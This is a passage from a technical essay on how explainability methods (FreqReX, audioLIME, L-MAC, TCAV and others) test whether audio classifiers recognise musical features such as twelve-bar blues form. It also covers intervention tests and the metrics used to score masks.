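- A *necessary* subset also gets the original label by itself, and deleting it from the recording changes the label. Again, no smaller part of it meets both conditions.
- A *complete* subset is sufficient and necessary, and also gets the same score as the whole recording.

A toy example shows why one definition would not be enough. A recording has four frequencies, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and a classifier labels it "blues" if it detects either *c* or both *a* and *b*. Then {*c*} is sufficient, but it is not necessary under the second definition, because *a* and *b* still get the label when *c* is deleted. {*a*, *c*} is necessary, because it gets the label by itself and the remaining *b* and *d* do not. If {*a*, *c*} scored 0.95 for blues and the whole recording scored 0.90, a complete subset would need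 more frequencies to bring the score down to 0.90.

Each frequency also has a *responsibility*, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient subset that contains it.

| Frequency | Smallest sufficient subset containing it | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | {*a*, *b*} | 1/2 |
| *b* | {*a*, *b*} | 1/2 |
| *c* | {*c*} | 1 |
| *d* | none | 0 |

No computer could try every subset of 240,000 frequencies, so FreqReX estimates responsibility. It divides the frequencies into a few groups, which need not be neighbours, and queries the model on different combinations of the groups. It splits the groups that matter and repeats the process on the pieces. It then repeats the whole procedure with new divisions, adding the results to the earlier ones, until another round barely changes the overall pattern.

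Next, the tool ranks the frequencies by responsibility and adds them one at a time, starting from silence. It records a sufficient subset when the original label appears, a necessary one when deleting the frequencies added so far would also change the label, and a complete one when the score matches the original to two decimal places. The label may appear and then vanish as more frequencies are added, so Kelly and Chockler require it to hold for five steps in a row, with at least half the original score. The tool never checks whether it could drop an earlier frequency, so the subsets it finds may be larger than the definitions require.

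Kelly and Chockler ran FreqReX on five public genre classifiers, all adapted from large general-purpose audio models. The classifiers needed very few frequencies to identify blues. Kelly and Chockler also took the parts of many blues clips that were sufficient for that classification, played them all at once and checked whether the model still classified the result as blues.

| Model | Frequencies sufficient for "blues" (average) | Success rate when superimposed |
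|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 0.26% | 100% |
| DistilHuBERT, first version | 1.22% | 99% |
| DistilHuBERT, second version | 2.03% | 95% |
| AST | 3.68% | 58% |
| Wav2Vec2 | 6.27% | 57% |

The models usually gave the superimposed signals the same label, although the signals did not sound to a person like music of any particular genre. No chord progression could be recognisable with dozens of songs playing on top of each other, so the models did not need one to produce the label. Chords may still have played a part when the models labelled the original clips. In the toy example, *c* was enough for "blues", but *a* and *b* would have produced the label without it.

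If a model used the order of the chords, FreqReX would have trouble detecting it. Each of its tones lasts the full thirty seconds, so no tone corresponds to bar 5 alone. Reordering the bars leaves the frequencies in the recording much the same and mostly changes how they line up in time. The tool can show that a label depended on some part of the spectrum, but it can't identify "IV arrives in bar 5" as the cause. Kelly and Chockler write that none of the systems they investigated appears to use relevant musical knowledge. Their results fit that conclusion, but Kelly and Chockler did not test it by varying the chords.

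They also found that altering a single frequency was sometimes enough to change a label. The abstract gives a rate of 58 per cent, but that is the highest among the five genre models, and the others range from 18 to 48 per cent. No musician would change their mind about a song over one frequency in 240,000, so the result shows that these labels are fragile. The altered frequency was not necessarily the reason for the original label, though, because a small change can reverse a decision that many other features had already made close.

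Kelly and Chockler are right not to call these subsets explanations. Even if a list of several hundred frequencies is true of the model, it may give a musician nothing to compare with the reference reason.

### A paired test for the twelve-bar blues

To find out whether a label depended on the chords, a checker can change the chords and the sound separately. Researchers who plant a shortcut during training know what to look for, but a checker with a finished model doesn't, and so has to vary both. The same design works for speech, when researchers alter a recording before a model judges it. Rodríguez-Algarra (2019) says in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions* that an advantage of editing the audio is that the two conditions contain matching recordings. But editing can't control everything, since changing the key of a B.B. King recording,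 for example, doesn't change the artist.

The test starts with recordings that the model correctly labels "twelve-bar blues", each with a known chorus start and at least one full chorus inside the model's window. The checker makes four versions of each:

- **New key.** The checker moves the whole recording up or down by one or two semitones, which leaves the form intact.
- **New instruments.** Other players, or software instruments, perform the same chords at the same times without a guitar.
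- **Broken form.** The checker swaps the first two four-bar phrases of every chorus. The guitar, the singer and the number of bars of each chord stay the same.
- **Harmless cuts.** The checker swaps bars 1 and 2 with bars 3 and 4. In the basic progression all four are I, so the form survives, but the recording has as many joins as the broken version.

The key change should be a whole number of semitones. A shift of half a semitone would also change the tuning, and the checker could not tell which change had affected the label. *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification* (Qin and Lerch, 2019) uses pitch-shifting to show that a genre classifier may depend on tuning frequency, the pitch to which musicians tune their instruments.

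Breaking the form also takes care, because some reorderings leave it intact. Three phrases can go in six orders, but three of those are the original loop starting at different phrases. A checker who moved the last phrase to the front would still have a repeating twelve-bar blues, which the model might correctly classify as a clip that starts mid-chorus. Swapping bars 9 and 10 doesn't break the form either, since V may occur in either bar. Swapping the first two phrases does break it. The result is IV, IV, I, I, then I, I, I, I, then V, IV, I, I, which has the wrong chord in bars 1 and 5, and starting the loop elsewhere doesn't fix it.

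The numbers below are invented to show how the scoring works. Each of four classifiers correctly labelled 100 recordings, and the middle columns show how many kept the label after each change. The last column counts the recordings that, as they should, kept the label in the first three versions and lost it when the form broke.

| Invented classifier | New key | New instruments | Harmless cuts | Broken form | All four right |
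|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 91 | 97 | 7 | 85 |
| B | 95 | 12 | 98 | 94 | 2 |
| C | 93 | 58 | 96 | 52 | 21 |
| D | 41 | 33 | 36 | 30 | 4 |

Classifier A mostly relied on the form. B relied on the instruments, and its label rarely changed when the chords moved. D lost the label after almost any change, including the harmless cuts. It lost 70 labels out of 100 when the form was broken, so someone who looked only at that column might credit it with recognising the form.

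C's totals could describe several different models, so the checker has to look at each recording separately. Here is an invented breakdown of its 100 recordings:

| | Lost the label when the form broke | Kept the label when the form broke |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the label with new instruments | 24 | 34 |
| Lost the label with new instruments | 24 | 18 |

The label depended on the form for the 24 recordings at the top left and on the instruments for the 18 at the bottom right. It seems to have required both for the 24 at the bottom left.

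The 34 that survived each change on its own are harder to interpret. Either feature may have been enough without the other, like *c* and the pair *a* and *b* in the toy example, or the label may have depended on something that neither change affected, such as a shuffle rhythm. A fifth version, with both new instruments and a broken form, can distinguish these cases. If the label disappears, either feature was enough. If it remains, it depended on something else.

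The last column gives the strictest score because it requires the right result from the same recording four times. With 100 independent recordings, chance could move A's score of 85 by about seven points either way. The uncertainty would be larger if the recordings came from only a few artists, as in GTZAN.

### When altered recordings are unfamiliar

Edited recordings may be unlike any of the ordinary recordings a model learned from. A classifier with ten labels must still return one of those labels, even for noise. If a label disappears after an edit, the edit may have removed what the label depended on, or the model may be responding unpredictably to an unfamiliar sound.

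Kelly and Chockler argue that FreqReX runs less of this risk than methods that cover parts of an image, because silence is a natural neutral value for sound. They don't test this claim, and some of their results give reason to doubt it. When they deleted the necessary subset from each clip and ran the models on what was left, the first version of DistilHuBERT labelled 409 of these remnants hip-hop and the second labelled 280 hip-hop, while Whisper and Wav2Vec2 labelled most of them classical.

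The models also needed the fewest frequencies for those labels. Both DistilHuBERT models needed at most 0.30 per cent for hip-hop, and Whisper and Wav2Vec2 needed at most 0.20 per cent for classical. This suggests that some models have a default label for sparse or strange sounds. For those models, a tiny sufficient subset may reflect the default more than the music. Blues was also common among the DistilHuBERT remnants, so the small percentages those models needed for blues may have the same cause.

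The objection is weaker against Sturm's ballroom tests. Unfamiliar sound might explain why correct labels became wrong, but it doesn't easily explain why small speed changes corrected all sixteen mistakes. The speed changes that corrected them also followed a pattern, moving the recordings towards the typical tempo of their dances. Sturm also listened to several of the altered recordings to confirm that they still sounded good.

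In the paired test, the harmless cuts help show whether the editing itself changes the label. They sound about as edited as the broken form does, so if the model drops the label only for the broken form, the joins are unlikely to be the reason. The chord order in the broken form is also unfamiliar, but the test is meant to measure that difference. The new instruments are harder to defend, especially if they come from software, so a checker should also re-create the original guitar with the same software and see whether the model still gives the same label. Training the model on edited recordings would make the edits familiar, but the results would then apply to the retrained model.

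A checker can also look for the same contrast in unedited recordings. Parker's "Now's the Time" has the form but lacks the guitar, and plenty of rock songs have the guitar but use a different form. These recordings also differ in artist, decade, studio and many other ways, so they make a poor test by themselves, but their weaknesses are different from those of the edited versions. If a model misses Parker's tune, accepts the rock songs and also behaves like classifier B in the paired test, guitar tone is a much better explanation than unfamiliar sound.

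## Explanations that highlight parts of the recording

The paired test takes a lot of editing, and the checker has to guess beforehand what to change. Some explanation methods automate a similar process for one recording at a time. They pick out the part of the sound that seems to have contributed most to the label and let a person see or hear it. For "Why I Sing the Blues" that might be the guitar, or a few seconds from the middle of a chorus. This selection of times, frequencies or both is called a *mask*.

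### Switching instruments on and off

audioLIME is the method that exposed the drums in the guitar-or-piano experiment. Haunschmid and colleagues based it on LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a general technique that switches parts of an input off and fits a simple formula to the results. audioLIME works as follows:

1. A source-separation program splits the recording into instruments, such as bass, drums, guitar and piano.
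2. audioLIME mixes them back together in every possible combination. Four instruments give 16 mixes, and six give 64.
3. The classifier scores each mix for the label that needs explaining.
4. audioLIME fits a linear model to the scores: score ≈ *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …, where each *z* is 1 if that instrument is in the mix and 0 if it isn't.
5. The instrument with the largest positive weight *w* is the explanation, and the user can listen to it.

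Earlier versions of LIME for music cut the spectrogram into patches, as if it were a photograph. One version used about 300 patches, too many to try every combination, so it relied on 50,000 random samples per explanation. Random sampling can give a different explanation each time. audioLIME avoids this problem because it uses instruments instead of patches, and there are few enough to try every combination. Its mixes also still sound like music.

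As an example, the linear model could be applied to two hypothetical classifiers on a recording in which only the guitar and bass affect the score for "twelve-bar blues". One classifier relies on guitar tone, and the other relies on the chords, which it can follow from either instrument.

| Mix | Relies on guitar tone | Relies on chords |
|---|---|---|
| Guitar and bass | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Guitar only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
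| Bass only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Weight for guitar** | **0.8** | **0.4** |
| **Weight for bass** | **0.0** | **0.4** |

(LIME usually gives more influence to mixes that are closer to the original. These weights count all four equally.)

The weights distinguish the classifiers here, but someone who saw 0.4 for guitar and 0.4 for bass would still have to infer that the two instruments share the chords. The linear model also fits the second classifier badly. It predicts a score of 1.1 for the full recording because it can't represent "either one is enough". If the bass player stayed on one note throughout, the bass alone would no longer reveal the chords. The second column would then match the first, so audioLIME would give the same explanation for a classifier that used the chords and one that used the guitar's tone.

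Haunschmid and colleagues acknowledge that audioLIME can identify an instrument but not which aspect of its sound mattered. They applied it to a public music tagger that labels three-second snippets and averages the results. In 478 snippets from six songs tagged "Hip-Hop", the vocals contributed most to high scores. That may have been because of rapping or some other property of the voice.

The experiment with the planted drum shortcut used two sets of classifiers, one trained on mixes that also included strings, and several ways of separating the instruments, including the original separate tracks. When the classifiers predicted guitar on the test set that paired drums with piano, audioLIME ranked the drums first between 99.4 and 100 per cent of the time. On ten untrained networks, its choice of instrument was random, as it should be, because those networks had learned no pattern to explain.

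But the shortcut was an entire instrument, which is what audioLIME can identify. The experiment shows that the method can find a shortcut of that kind, but not what would happen with a classifier that relied on tempo, like Sturm's ballroom system. Every instrument in a recording has the same tempo, so audioLIME would still have to attribute the decision to one of them or spread the weight among them.

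### Training a network to choose the mask

L-MAC doesn't need a list of instruments. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, trained a second neural network, the decoder, to select any cells of the spectrogram that matter to the classifier. It works in four steps:

1. The classifier labels the recording, and the decoder receives the internal signals from four of the classifier's deepest layers.
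2. The decoder produces a mask *M* for the spectrogram *X*, with a 1 for each cell to keep and a 0 for each cell to remove.
3. The classifier scores the kept sound, *M* ⊙ *X*, and the removed sound, (1 − *M*) ⊙ *X*. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell.
4. Training adjusts the decoder, but not the classifier, to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = *a* × L(*M* ⊙ *X*) − *b* × L((1 − *M*) ⊙ *X*) + R(*M*)

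L is the cross-entropy, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to its original label. L is small when the classifier is still confident of that label. The loss is low if the kept sound gets the label and the removed sound does not. The constants *a* and *b* set the weight of each part, and R(*M*) is a penalty that grows with the size of the mask. The formula uses the classifier's own label even when it is wrong, so the decoder learns to explain wrong decisions as well as correct ones.

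L-MAC turns the kept cells back into sound using the phase of the original recording, which describes how the waves line up in time. A user can then listen to the result.

The first two terms can favor a mask that keeps the whole recording, and only the penalty can prevent that. Suppose a small mask keeps sound that gets the label with probability 0.8 and leaves behind sound that gets it with probability 0.1. With *a* and *b* both 1, the first two terms add up to 0.22 − 2.30 = −2.08. A mask that keeps everything might score 0.9 for the kept sound and, since only silence is left, 0.02 for the removed sound. The total is then 0.11 − 3.91 = −3.81, which is lower and therefore better. The second term rewards the largest possible mask in this example, although Paissan and colleagues say that it encourages smaller masks.

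Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, in *Listen to Interpret*, had already trained a network to produce explanations that people could listen to, built from a fixed stock of sound patterns. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the spectrogram *X* as *WH*, where *W* holds the patterns (100 of them in one experiment) and *H* records when each occurs and how strongly. The network takes the classifier's internal signals as input and predicts *H*. It is trained to make the patterns add up to the recording and to make a simple function of *H* reproduce the classifier's output. The patterns that contribute most to the label become the explanation.

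On ESC-50, a dataset of 50 kinds of everyday sound, the network's top label matched the classifier's for 65.7 per cent of clips, so it imitated the classifier badly on about a third. However, removing the patterns the network selected lowered the classifier's probability for its label by a median of 0.113 at the most inclusive setting, while removing the same number of random patterns had almost no effect.

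### Mixed sounds, noise and listeners

If a recording contains a dog and an alarm and the classifier labels it "dog", a good explanation should leave out most of the alarm. Parekh and colleagues tested this by adding either white noise as loud as the original clip or a sound from another class, without retraining anything. They posted examples online, analysed the results qualitatively, and concluded that the explanations could emphasise the right sound.

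Paissan and colleagues later measured results on a similar test, using their own adaptation of Listen to Interpret. They played only the highlighted sound to the classifier and counted how often it repeated its original label. They also asked fifteen people to rate explanations of mixed clips from 0 to 100 for how well each matched the part of the recording associated with the label. In the table, "fine-tuned" means that extra training brought the highlighted sound closer to the original recording.

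| Method | Same label, two sounds mixed | Same label, speech added | Average rating, new mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 81% | 83% | 64.0 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned | 70% | not given | 66.7 |
| Listen to Interpret | 35% | 18% | 50.8 |

L-MAC did better than Listen to Interpret on both measures, although L-MAC's inventors ran the comparison. The gap in ratings was smaller, 59.1 to 55.1, on four clips from the Listen to Interpret website.

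Fine-tuning L-MAC raised listeners' ratings but made its explanations less faithful to the classifier. The listeners knew the label and were told to consider sound quality, but they could not know what the classifier had used, so their ratings measure plausibility. A developer who used these ratings to choose between the two versions of L-MAC would have picked the less faithful one.

Parekh and colleagues also had fifteen people rate explanations of a classifier's decisions about New York street recordings. The explanations came from their own method, Listen to Interpret, and from SLIME, a version of LIME that switches off stretches of time or bands of frequency. Listeners preferred Listen to Interpret for music, dogs and alert signals, and SLIME for the impact sounds of machinery. The classifier had labelled every clip correctly and the source was always audible, so the study did not test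 how the explanations would sound when a classifier was wrong.

The "same label" test also has a weakness, because a mask that keeps the entire recording always passes it. Paissan and colleagues included such a mask for comparison in the test with added speech, and removing its contents lowered the classifier's score slightly more than removing L-MAC's selection did (0.35 against 0.33). Neither measure is very informative without the size of the mask. L-MAC's result is impressive because its masks covered an average of only 5 per cent of the spectrogram.

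They also replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, a few layers at a time. L-MAC's masks soon changed. The masks from GradCAM, a widely used method borrowed from image recognition, stayed practically the same, so they can't have reflected much of what the classifier had learned.

### How often a highlight finds a known cause

These tests mostly check whether the highlighted sound is enough to produce the label. In *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) tested whether LIME could find a cause they had added themselves. They used a network that detects singing in excerpts of about 1.6 seconds. In a first, informal test, they drew shapes on spectrograms of music without singing until the network detected a voice. LIME highlighted the drawings, which made it look trustworthy.

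Praher and colleagues then tested LIME on causes that were harder to see. They used an algorithm to find tiny changes, designed to make no difference to a human listener, that reversed the detector's decision. They divided each spectrogram into 20 rectangles, used LIME to pick the three most important, and added only the changes in those three to the original excerpt. If LIME had found the cause, these changes alone should have reversed the decision. They did so in only 21 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the type of change. Choosing the rectangles with the largest changes usually worked better, though a real user would not know which those were.

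The clearest version of the test changed only one rectangle, which was enough to reverse the decision. Overall, LIME ranked that rectangle first for less than half of the excerpts. That is far better than the 5 per cent expected from guessing, but not good enough to rely on for a single recording. LIME also reports a fidelity score, which measures how well its linear model fits, but the scores for right and wrong explanations overlapped so much that a user could not use them to tell which explanations were right.

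If an excerpt was already close to being labelled "singing", a tiny change could switch the label even though an expressive violin elsewhere in the excerpt contributed much more to the score. An explanation from LIME that named the violin would then be defensible. But it would still give the wrong answer to someone who wanted to know why the label had changed, and a high fidelity score might make them more confident in that answer.

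Removing a sound always means replacing it with something, even if that is silence. Kelly and Chockler considered silence a natural neutral value. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues tested that assumption on three classifiers and 1,100 clips in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026). When they silenced everything, two classifiers favoured the label "Silence" and the third favoured "Music". Random noise produced labels such as "White noise" and "Static", and filling each frequency band with its average level made one classifier output a label for the hum of mains electricity.

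Partial masks also moved classifiers' outputs in unexpected directions. As more of a recording returns, the outputs should move from those for the blank recording towards those for the whole one. García-Peguinho and colleagues found that 41 to 77 per cent of the movement went in other directions, depending on the classifier and the filler. LIME doesn't measure this sideways movement because it follows the score for only one label. Some of it may be legitimate, since a fragment of a recording can sound like something else. But when the filler was silence, the main sideways direction hardly changed with the amount masked in two of the three classifiers, which suggests that the filler caused much of the sideways movement.

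Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection*, avoid fillers by making the highlighted region 1 per cent louder. They then divide the change in the classifier's output by the size of the region. This keeps the recording natural, but it wouldn't help much with musical form, because a classifier that used the order of the chords would hardly react if bar 5 became 1 per cent louder.

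### Scoring a mask against a musician's marking

All of these tests compare a mask with the classifier. To measure plausibility, a checker can compare it with a person's marking of the same recording. Three scores are common:

- *Precision* is the share of the mask that lies inside the marking.
- *Recall* is the share of the marking that the mask covers.
- *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the time they share, divided by the total time that either of them covers.

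Suppose a musician listens to a 24-second chorus at 120 beats per minute and marks bars 5, 6, 9 and 10 of the basic progression, the four bars whose chord isn't I. These bars run from 8 to 12 seconds and from 16 to 20 seconds, for a total of 8 seconds. If an explanation highlights the 6 seconds from 4 to 10, it shares 2 seconds with the marking. Together they cover 6 + 8 − 2 = 12 seconds, so the IoU is 2/12, or 0.17.

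| Mask | Length | Shared with marking | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars 3 to 5 | 6 s | 2 s | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Whole chorus | 24 s | 8 s | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Bar 5 | 2 s | 2 s | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bars 5 and 9 | 4 s | 4 s | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bars 5, 6, 9 and 10 | 8 s | 8 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A mask over the whole chorus scores 8/24, or 0.33, although it doesn't single out any part of the chorus. It scores higher than the mask over bars 3 to 5, and even higher than a mask over only bar 5, where the IV chord arrives.

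The marking covers a third of the chorus, so about a third of a randomly placed mask would fall inside it. The first two rows both have a precision of exactly one third, which is no better than chance. One has twice the IoU of the other only because its mask is longer. A random mask of *m* seconds has an expected overlap of *m*/3, which gives an IoU of about *m*/(24 + 2*m*). That is 0.17 for 6 seconds, 0.25 for 12 and 0.33 for the full 24.

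Li and colleagues found this problem in real speech recordings in which synthetic speech replaced the original at known times. A language model that received only the audio got the highest IoU of the six set-ups they tried, 0.269. But it named very long stretches, and its answer fell entirely within the synthetic part for only 4.9 per cent of recordings. With guidance from LIME, that figure rose to 81.1 per cent while the IoU dropped to 0.157. Counting answers that fall entirely inside the synthetic part has the opposite bias, since a tiny interval can pass while missing nearly all the synthetic speech.

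*TRACE* (Morais, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for audio language models, corrects for length by dividing the share of the highlighting that falls on the relevant sound by that sound's share of the clip. Chance would give a result of 1. The first two rows in the table get 1, and the other three get 3. The correction deals with oversized masks, but it can't distinguish a mask over bar 5 from a perfect one, so a checker still needs to measure recall.

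Most methods produce a range of importance values, so someone has to decide how high a value must be to count as highlighted, and this choice affects the results. In *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*, Dumpis and Virtanen (2026) tested integrated gradients, a method that gradually turns a silent input into the real one and adds up how strongly the classifier's score responds to each part. The classifier identified household sounds and had never received any information about when they occurred. The best IoU was 0.39, against 0.19 for random highlighting, but it required highlighting 44 per cent of each clip. With the more usual cut-off of 20 per cent, IoU fell to 0.34. The most important moment lay inside the right sound 82.6 per cent of the time, against 28.3 per cent for random highlighting.

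Long, steady sounds scored best in their study. The score was 0.67 for electric shavers and toothbrushes but only 0.20 for dishes. Longer sounds also have higher chance scores, so each kind of sound needs to be compared with its own chance score. A low IoU may not mean the explanation is wrong. Dumpis and Virtanen point out that their classifier may respond mainly to the most distinctive moments of a sound, in which case a faithful mask would cover only those moments.

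The marking also depends on who makes it. *Echo* (2026) describes a model that listens again to parts of a recording before answering questions about it. For 150 questions, the paper compares the parts the model chose with segments that people had marked as critical. It notes that such markings are inevitably subjective and repeats the comparison with existing event times. In the blues example, another musician might mark every bar where the chord changes (5, 7, 9, 10 and 11). The two musicians' markings would share three of the six bars marked in total, an IoU of 0.5. As with chord annotations, an explanation that matched the second musician perfectly would still score only 0.5 against the first.

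### Why a mask can't express the order of the chords

The musician's reason is the order and timing of the chords. The marking records only that something important happens in bars 5, 6, 9 and 10, so even a perfect score would not show that an explanation had given that reason.

Suppose those bars contain three IVs and one V, with I everywhere else. The mask over the four bars is the same whichever one contains the V, but the sequence meets the short reference for a twelve-bar blues if the V is in bar 9 or 10 and doesn't if it is in bar 5 or 6. Someone who listened to the highlighted sound could hear which chord came first, but not the opening bars of I that show where the chorus begins and which chord is home. The mask over bars 3 to 5 scored no better than chance, but it at least lets a listener hear the harmony move from I to IV.

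A classifier that relied on guitar tone rather than chords could also produce the perfect mask. If the guitarist happened to play loudest in bars 5, 6, 9 and 10, those bars would have the most influence on the label, and the mask would match the musician's marking exactly.

A classifier that used the whole form would probably get a worse score. It would need most of the chorus to give the label, so L-MAC's decoder would have to keep most of the chorus. The mask would be close to the one in the second row of the table, with an IoU of about 0.33. This would be a faithful explanation of a classifier that was right for the right reason, but it would look just like an explanation that had selected nothing. The paired test can distinguish these cases, because a classifier that used the form would stop giving the label when the first two phrases were swapped.

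The same problem arises with sounds much simpler than music. Morais and colleagues asked five models questions such as whether a dog barked before a door slammed, using ten-second scenes assembled from separate recordings. They silenced short windows of each scene to measure how much each window contributed to the answer. The answer depends on both the bark and the slam, so a good explanation highlights both sounds whether the right answer is yes or no. The models often located the relevant sounds but did not reliably use them to reach the right answer. Questions about order and counting were the hardest.

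### The phoneme study

Comparing highlights with human markings works much better when the evidence is in one place. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, tested explanations of a model that recognises phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, such as the "d" in "dark". They used recordings of 630 speakers reading the same sentence from TIMIT, a collection in which linguists had marked where each phoneme begins and ends.

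For each phoneme in the transcript, LIME silenced different parts of the recording and ranked them by how much silencing them changed that phoneme. Wu and colleagues compared plain LIME with two variations that silenced only parts within a short sliding window. One used the linguists' segments, and the other cut the recording into 70-millisecond slices. The table shows how often the linguists' segment for a phoneme appeared near the top of the ranking.

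| Method | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LIME | 40% | 62% | 67% |
| Sliding window, linguists' segments | 49% | 76% | 83% |
| Sliding window, equal slices | 86% | 96% | 97% |
| Random order, equal slices | 3% | 12% | 16% |

The 96 per cent is high partly because of how it was scored. Nearly 40 per cent of the linguists' segments overlapped more than one equal slice, usually two, and Wu and colleagues counted a success if any of those slices ranked high enough. They acknowledge that this made it easier for the equal slices to score well. But even the version without that advantage did far better than a random ranking, which put the right segment in the top three about 9 per cent of the time.

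In *Listening with Attention*, a newer study of speech recognition, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) found that two explanation methods can match marked times about equally well but differ in faithfulness. They compared explanations for whole words with word times that software had worked out from the transcripts. On one of their two models, a method called SaCo scored 0.73 for this match and their own method scored 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own method did better on their tests of faithfulness, which included removing the highlighted sound and measuring how far the recogniser's confidence fell.

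Wu and colleagues chose phonemes partly because the task is local. A phoneme's neighbours may affect how a recogniser classifies it, but sounds from much earlier in the sentence rarely do. The segments in their recordings lasted 78 milliseconds on average, and a linguist who marks one has nearly marked the reason for its label. A 24-second chorus is about 300 times as long, and the reason for its label lies in how the bars relate to each other.

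A two-second F chord is IV in the key of C and I in the key of F. It may sound exactly the same in both, and only the rest of the chorus shows which it is. Silencing a phoneme removes most of the evidence for it, but a musician who missed bar 5 could probably still recognise the blues from the other eleven bars. LIME might therefore give bar 5 a low rank even if the classifier used the chords properly.

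The sliding window worked well for phonemes but would make this problem worse, because it assumes that distant parts of the recording don't affect the label. In a twelve-bar blues at 120 beats per minute, the return to the I chord in bar 11 comes twenty seconds after the I chord that opened the chorus. A window of a few bars would never silence both at once, so it could not reveal that a classifier needed at least one of them to find the key.

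## Explanations in musical concepts

Concepts are properties that people can name, such as a shuffle rhythm or a move to IV in bar 5, so a checker can compare them directly with the reference reason. A mask can mark bar 5 but can't show that the harmony moves to IV there. It is difficult, however, to link a concept's name to something inside the model, because no part of the model is labelled as representing a chord.

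### Concept activation vectors

A neural network processes a recording in layers. Each layer turns the numbers from the one before into new numbers, called activations. In 2018, Kim and colleagues published a method for finding concepts among the activations of image classifiers, for example to test whether stripes make a network more likely to answer "zebra". They called it Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. For the twelve-bar blues, it would work like this:

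1. The checker collects perhaps thirty recordings that move to IV in bar 5 and thirty that don't.
2. The network processes all sixty, and the checker saves the activations of one layer. If the layer has 1,000 activations, each recording becomes a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions.
3. A simple classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of points. The direction at right angles to that boundary, towards the recordings with the move, is the concept activation vector, **v**.
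4. For any recording *x*, the checker calculates how the score for "twelve-bar blues" would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

S(*x*) = ∇g(f(*x*)) · **v**

Here f(*x*) is the list of activations, and g is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score. The gradient ∇g lists how fast the score rises with each activation, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If S is positive, a small step towards the concept raises the score. The TCAV score for a label is the share of its recordings for which S is positive.

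The answer depends heavily on the examples. Suppose a layer has only two activations, *t* for guitar tone and *m* for the move to IV, and the network's blues score is 2*t*. The gradient is then (2, 0), so the move doesn't affect the score.

| Examples the checker collected | **v** | S |
|---|---|---|
| The same guitars in both groups | (0, 1) | 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Blues guitar mostly in the group with the move | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2 |

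With the second collection, the checker would wrongly conclude that the move to IV raises the blues score. It would be safer to use each recording twice, once unchanged and once with I in place of IV in bars 5 and 6, so that both groups have the same guitar and singer.

Directions that mix concepts are common in practice. *Learning Unsupervised Hierarchies of Audio Concepts* (2022) found that concept vectors trained on music spectrograms were often close together when the concepts were associated, so many responded to the same recording. A vector for the move to the IV chord could easily end up near one for bent guitar notes.

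The TCAV score also ignores the size of S, so a concept that slightly raises the label's score for every recording gets the same TCAV score as one that raises it a lot. If only a weighted sum lies between the layer and the label's score, the gradient and therefore S are the same for every recording, so S can't explain why a particular recording got the label.

### What makes a piece sound like Mozart to a network

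*Concept-Based Techniques for "Musicologist-friendly" Explanations in a Deep Music Classifier* (Foscarin, Hoedt and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to apply this approach to a trained music model. The model took twenty seconds of piano music, as a grid of 88 keys by 400 time steps, and chose among thirteen composers with 93 per cent accuracy.

The researchers tested three concepts, with thirty excerpts for each: Alberti bass, a left-hand pattern that plays the notes of a chord one after another; contrapuntal texture, in which several independent melodies run at once; and music that is difficult to play. They repeated each test with ten sets of random excerpts for comparison and kept the statistically significant results.

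| Concept | Raised the score for | Lowered the score for |
|---|---|---|
| Alberti bass | Bach, Haydn, Mozart, Beethoven, Brahms | Chopin, Liszt, Debussy, Scriabin, Rachmaninoff |
| Difficult to play | Schumann, Liszt, Scriabin, Rachmaninoff | Bach, Haydn, Mozart |
| Contrapuntal texture | Bach, Mozart | Schubert, Chopin, Liszt, Debussy |

Much of this is what a musicologist would expect, such as Alberti bass for Mozart and difficulty for Liszt, but Alberti bass for Bach and Brahms is odd. Foscarin and colleagues suspect the network did not separate Alberti bass from something else, since all their examples of it also had fairly simple harmony.

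The result for Bach and counterpoint is weak evidence because the contrapuntal examples were all Bach fugues. A direction that separates Bach fugues from random piano music could just as well represent "Bach" as counterpoint, and a step in that direction would naturally raise the score for Bach. The classifiers in step 3 separated the concept examples from the random ones with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but this doesn't show which shared property of the concept examples they used.

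Twenty seconds is also short for musical form. A twelve-bar chorus fits in that time only at 144 beats per minute or faster. Foscarin and colleagues left concepts that take longer to unfold, such as the structure of a piece, to future work.

### Showing examples instead of names

TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thinks of. Foscarin and colleagues therefore tried a second method, which breaks the activations down into a few recurring components. The user has to work out what concept each component represents from the five excerpts where it is strongest and the five where it is weakest. Three to five components were enough to preserve the network's choices between two composers. One component that favoured Chopin over Bach seemed to represent fast runs in parallel or broken thirds, sixths and octaves, though it may have mixed in a second, unrelated concept. Some components were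 hard to name.

*APEX* (Kawa, Howil and colleagues, 2026) also explains by example, but for sound classifiers. It shows a label alongside *prototypes*, which are training recordings that produced a similar response in the network. The network's activations come in channels, and one channel may respond to several kinds of sound. APEX multiplies the channels by a matrix *U*, chosen so that each new channel responds to as narrow a range of sounds as possible. It then multiplies the final layer's weights *W* by the inverse of *U*, which leaves the scores unchanged because *W U*⁻¹ *U* = *W*.

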